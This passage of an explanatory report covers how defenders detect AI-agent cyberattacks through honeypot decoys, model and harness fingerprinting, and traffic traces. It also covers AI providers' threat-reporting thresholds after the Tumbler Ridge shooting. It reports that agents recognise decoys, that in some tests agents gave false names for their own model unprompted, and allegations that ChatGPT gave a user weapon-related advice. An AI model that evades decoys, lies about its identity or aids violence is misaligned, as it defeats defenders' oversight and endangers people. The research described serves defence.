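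Anthropic reports that the Russian group GTG-20006 took over victims' WhatsApp accounts by linking them to browsers it controlled. The group suppressed read receipts so that victims wouldn't notice while it copied their conversations in bulk. At least two former senior Ukrainian officials were among the targets. A victim who checked the app's list of linked devices could still have found an unfamiliar entry. WhatsApp could also look for a single group of machines linked to many unrelated accounts.

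### Decoys for AI agents

Lind's newspaper can also set traps by listing an invented reporter in its staff directory or leaving a file containing a password that opens nothing of value. Nobody has a legitimate reason to write to the reporter or use the password, so either event is a good sign that someone is collecting information about the paper, though it doesn't show whether that person is using AI.

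In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) used deliberately vulnerable decoy servers to detect attacks by AI agents. The servers contained hidden instructions that a language model might obey but a person would probably ignore. The researchers also used response times to distinguish agents from other attackers.

Hidden instructions have since become a poor test for AI agents. Pasquini and colleagues tried a published instruction on five recent models, and no agent gave its name in any of the 30 runs. In the 21 runs that they could analyse for suspicion, every agent recognised the trick, and 12 also called the server a trap.

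The team's own decoys disguise the steps that identify an agent as part of its task. In one, an agent finds a server that appears to hold passwords for electrical substations. To open a session, it must enter the name of the model it runs on. To get the passwords, it must then write several short work records, such as a log entry and a plan for undoing a change. The researchers compare the wording with samples from known models. Another decoy identifies the harness, for example by delaying a reply for 150 seconds, because harnesses differ in how long they wait for a slow command.

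Pasquini and colleagues set 15 models loose on the decoys with various harnesses and tasks.

| What they identified | Basis | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The name the agent gave | 84–90% |
| Model | Its writing alone | 45–54% |
| Model | The name, or the writing if it gave no usable name | 91–92% |
| Harness, out of four | How it handled passwords, delays and parallel tasks | 92% |

Guessing among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time, so the writing contains some evidence of which model produced it, but not enough to identify the model reliably. In 32% of runs the agent gave at least one false name, usually that of a retired model or a placeholder, although no one had told it to lie. The team discarded names on a list of common false ones and took the first plausible name left. That name was correct in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for the first name given.

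When the researchers told six models to give a particular false name, the name they gave was correct only 8% of the time, but their writing still identified them in 77% of runs. These six models were easier to identify than average. When they weren't told to lie, the same method identified them correctly in 81% of runs, compared with 54% across all 15 models.

Every attacker in these experiments was an AI agent, so the results show how well a decoy distinguishes one agent from another, but not how often it would misclassify a person as an agent. A human hacker could fill in the same field and might use a chatbot to write the work records.

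Decoys have also caught agents outside the laboratory. A small deployment by Pasquini and colleagues recorded real attack attempts, including one by a DeepSeek model in a harness the team had never tested. They call such findings sparse and give no total. The Amazon decoys that recorded ARTEX agents hunting for AI keys belong to a much larger network, MadPot. According to Moses on Amazon's security blog, the requests they captured over about a month included the agents' operating memory from real campaigns. Such memory is very good evidence that AI was involved. The Vanguard USA reports that one campaign used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Amazon had moderate confidence that separate groups linked to China were responsible.

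A decoy works only while the attacker believes it is real. *Rouxii*, an attack agent described by Pasquini and colleagues, recognised open-source decoys 97% of the time when its instructions included clues to look for, and 19% of the time when they did not. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decoys and language models, also concludes that attackers' models could learn to recognise decoys automatically.

Language models can also help defenders. *Honeyval* (2026) tested decoy websites in which a model writes the replies. These websites fooled most of the attacking agents and kept most of them busy longer than a decoy with fixed rules did. On average, they also cost less to run than the attacks on them. That cost advantage could disappear if an agent writes a short script that sends many requests, since the decoy's model has to process each one separately.

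### Traces of automated attacks

Many automated attacks are easy to spot without a decoy. In November Google said the attack frameworks now in use "trade stealth for velocity", according to Help Net Security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* adds that the frameworks leave "recognizable identifiers" in their traffic and traces in their code. Google has written detection rules for ARTEX based on its behaviour and volume of activity. According to iAfrica, the FBI tells organisations to watch for bursts of automated requests, unexpected changes to passwords or privileges, and large transfers of data.

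The FBI also warns that ARTEX works so fast that defenders have little time to respond, even when its noisy traffic sets off an alarm, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If a three-hour intrusion began at midnight and the newspaper's security staff started work at nine, they would arrive six hours after it ended.

Investigators can also look for the attackers' machines. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels openly reachable on the internet by early November. Some people use ARTEX for authorised testing, and some criminals will have hidden their panels, so this figure doesn't measure how many criminals use it.

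An organisation may also discover an operation through its own AI bill, if hackers have stolen its access to a model. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant investigated cases in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and that the worst reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. A hacker who uses a stolen key sparingly may keep access for longer. Anthropic says that one of the criminals linked to ShinyHunters used a victim's key for about three weeks.

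Other attacks have been harder to detect. Help Net Security reports that in the six-hour password theft Mandiant investigated, the agents changed their internet addresses without human help. They also worked from inside a victim's cloud account, so their traffic came from a legitimate company's addresses. Trend Micro describes agents that wrote new hacking tools during the attack, so security software was less likely to recognise the tools from a list of known ones.

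Google expects agents to become stealthier as the tools improve. Its observation may also describe careless attackers better than careful ones, because investigators mostly study intrusions they have noticed.

### Telling an agent from a skilled person

Investigators who have neither the attacker's files nor the AI provider's logs must rely on weaker signs of AI use, such as the speed of the attack or the style of the code.

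In early 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate security devices in over 55 countries, according to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Amazon as saying that the criminal's software failed on unusual cases in a way typical of unrefined AI-generated code. The criminal also struggled to adapt when a plan met resistance. The combination of wide reach and little skill suggests AI, but fragile code alone is weak evidence, since people in a hurry write it too. A good programmer could also remove this clue by fixing the code before using it.

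Speed can also be a misleading sign of an AI agent. Moses reports that on 17 October MadPot recorded an attempt to exploit a flaw in the programming language PHP, four days before the flaw was publicly disclosed. An AI agent or a person may have found the flaw, or someone may have leaked it. The attacker used an anonymising network, so the IP address does little to identify them.

AI also makes it harder to work out who is behind an attack. Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable clue, since a lone hacker can now run a campaign that would once have needed a skilled team. Similar methods are also weaker evidence of a common source than they used to be. Trend Micro followed two groups whose tactics looked strikingly alike because both used AI agents. It concluded that they were probably distinct, mainly because one worked in Spanish and the other in Portuguese. Identifying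 the model would not have shown whether they were the same group, because thousands of unrelated people use the same model.

The distinction often makes no difference to Lind. She should report a suspicious email to the newspaper's security staff and not click the link, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. If someone has stolen her password, she has to change it either way.

Whether the attacker is an AI agent matters more to security staff while the attack is still under way. If they suspect an agent, they have a stronger reason to let software cut off a compromised account at once, without waiting for human review. They should also expect other victims, because the same agents may be attacking hundreds of organisations, and they can ask the AI provider to preserve its records. If the agent has acted without orders, its operator may be willing to stop it once told what it is doing.

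### The Tumbler Ridge decision

Authorities usually depend on others to report threats, and an AI provider may know of one months before anyone is hurt. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims were at the local school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the year before.

Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that in June 2025 an automated system flagged posts in which the shooter described gun violence. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police, and the company decided against it.

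OpenAI's rule for referring users to police required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company had found no credible or imminent planning. OpenAI defended its high threshold, saying that an unannounced police visit can distress the person visited and that referrals raise privacy concerns.

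The requirement that a threat be "imminent" probably ruled out a referral, whatever the employees thought of the posts, because the attack was eight months away. Such a rule suits someone who is about to attack, but it can miss someone who is only starting to plan. A referral might still have helped, because police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and could have combined OpenAI's information with their own. It might also have led only to another visit that made no difference.

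The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI discovered her other account only after police had released her name.

Later press reports made more serious allegations about the conversations. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) covers an article alleging that ChatGPT vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relayed a further allegation that ChatGPT had given her advice on weapons accessories in the months before the attack. If any of these exchanges took place before the ban, they would make OpenAI's decision harder to defend, and if any took place afterward, they would show that the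 ban had led her to use an account that OpenAI hadn't connected to her.

After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would get better at catching banned users who return, strengthen its procedures for contacting the police and set up a direct point of contact with the police. But Castanet quotes it as promising to act when conversations "cross the line into an imminent and credible risk". That is close to the old threshold, so the new procedures alone might not have led to a referral in June 2025.

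Changes to the law have been slower. In March British Columbia's premier said OpenAI would join the province in calling for a national reporting standard, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). By September the province had sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn police, and alleged that the company never delivered the reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Days later, the province's attorney general said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

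### The harm of mistaken reports

A lower threshold would also send police to many more people who were never going to hurt anyone. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that automatic reporting of child abuse images had ensnared parents who photographed their child in the bath. He also pointed to innocent people who struggled to get their names off no-fly lists. A company that looks for violent intent has to decide whether a user is serious, or is role-playing or describing a fantasy.

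If one flagged user in a thousand would go on to attack someone, reporting all of them would produce 999 mistaken reports for each attacker. Some of the people wrongly reported would be novelists, and others would be people in distress who had told a chatbot about violent thoughts because they were afraid to tell a doctor. People in distress may stop telling anyone about such thoughts if they learn that their conversations may be reported to the police.

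A lower threshold would be easier to justify if a report didn't automatically lead to a police visit. A provider could send less urgent cases to a trained team that checks them against existing police and health records before anyone makes a visit. This would probably have suited the June 2025 posts better than either no report or an emergency call. But it would also give the authorities a file on many people who had done nothing wrong, so the team would need strict rules on what it kept and for how long.

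The question will come up again, since ICCT has counted at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI since the start of 2025. But a rule about serious physical harm does little for Lind, because the contractor wants to identify her source and have him sacked, which may ruin the man's life without putting anyone in physical danger. A referral can also make matters worse if the user works for the authorities. Reporting the Chinese cyber police unit's requests to the local police, for example, would only have let the operator know that somebody had noticed.

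### Sharing warnings

Companies can also warn each other about users who move between their models. For example, a tip from OpenAI about returning users led Anthropic to the influence operation in Kenya. An account name or web address that means little by itself can become useful when another company searches its own records for it.

Anthropic says it shares intelligence "where appropriate", which doesn't tell outsiders how often it does so or how much it passes on.

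Technical traces, such as lists of suspicious internet addresses, are the easiest to share because they don't normally contain private conversations. The FBI marked its ARTEX alert as free to pass on without restriction, NDTV Profit reports. A user's chats are harder to share because they can include personal details about other people, and because privacy law and promises to customers limit what a company may hand over. If Lind's account triggered a false alarm, a provider that shared her conversations could spread her source's name to several more companies.

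Competition is another obstacle, because a company that explains how a user got past its safeguards also tells its rivals where those safeguards are weak. Anthropic is also unlikely to cooperate closely with the Chinese laboratories it accuses of copying Claude, even though ARTEX users mostly chose Chinese models.

Mistakes can spread through the same channels. If one company wrongly labels Lind a stalker and the others act on its warning, she could lose access to several models at once and have no easy way to find out which company made the error.
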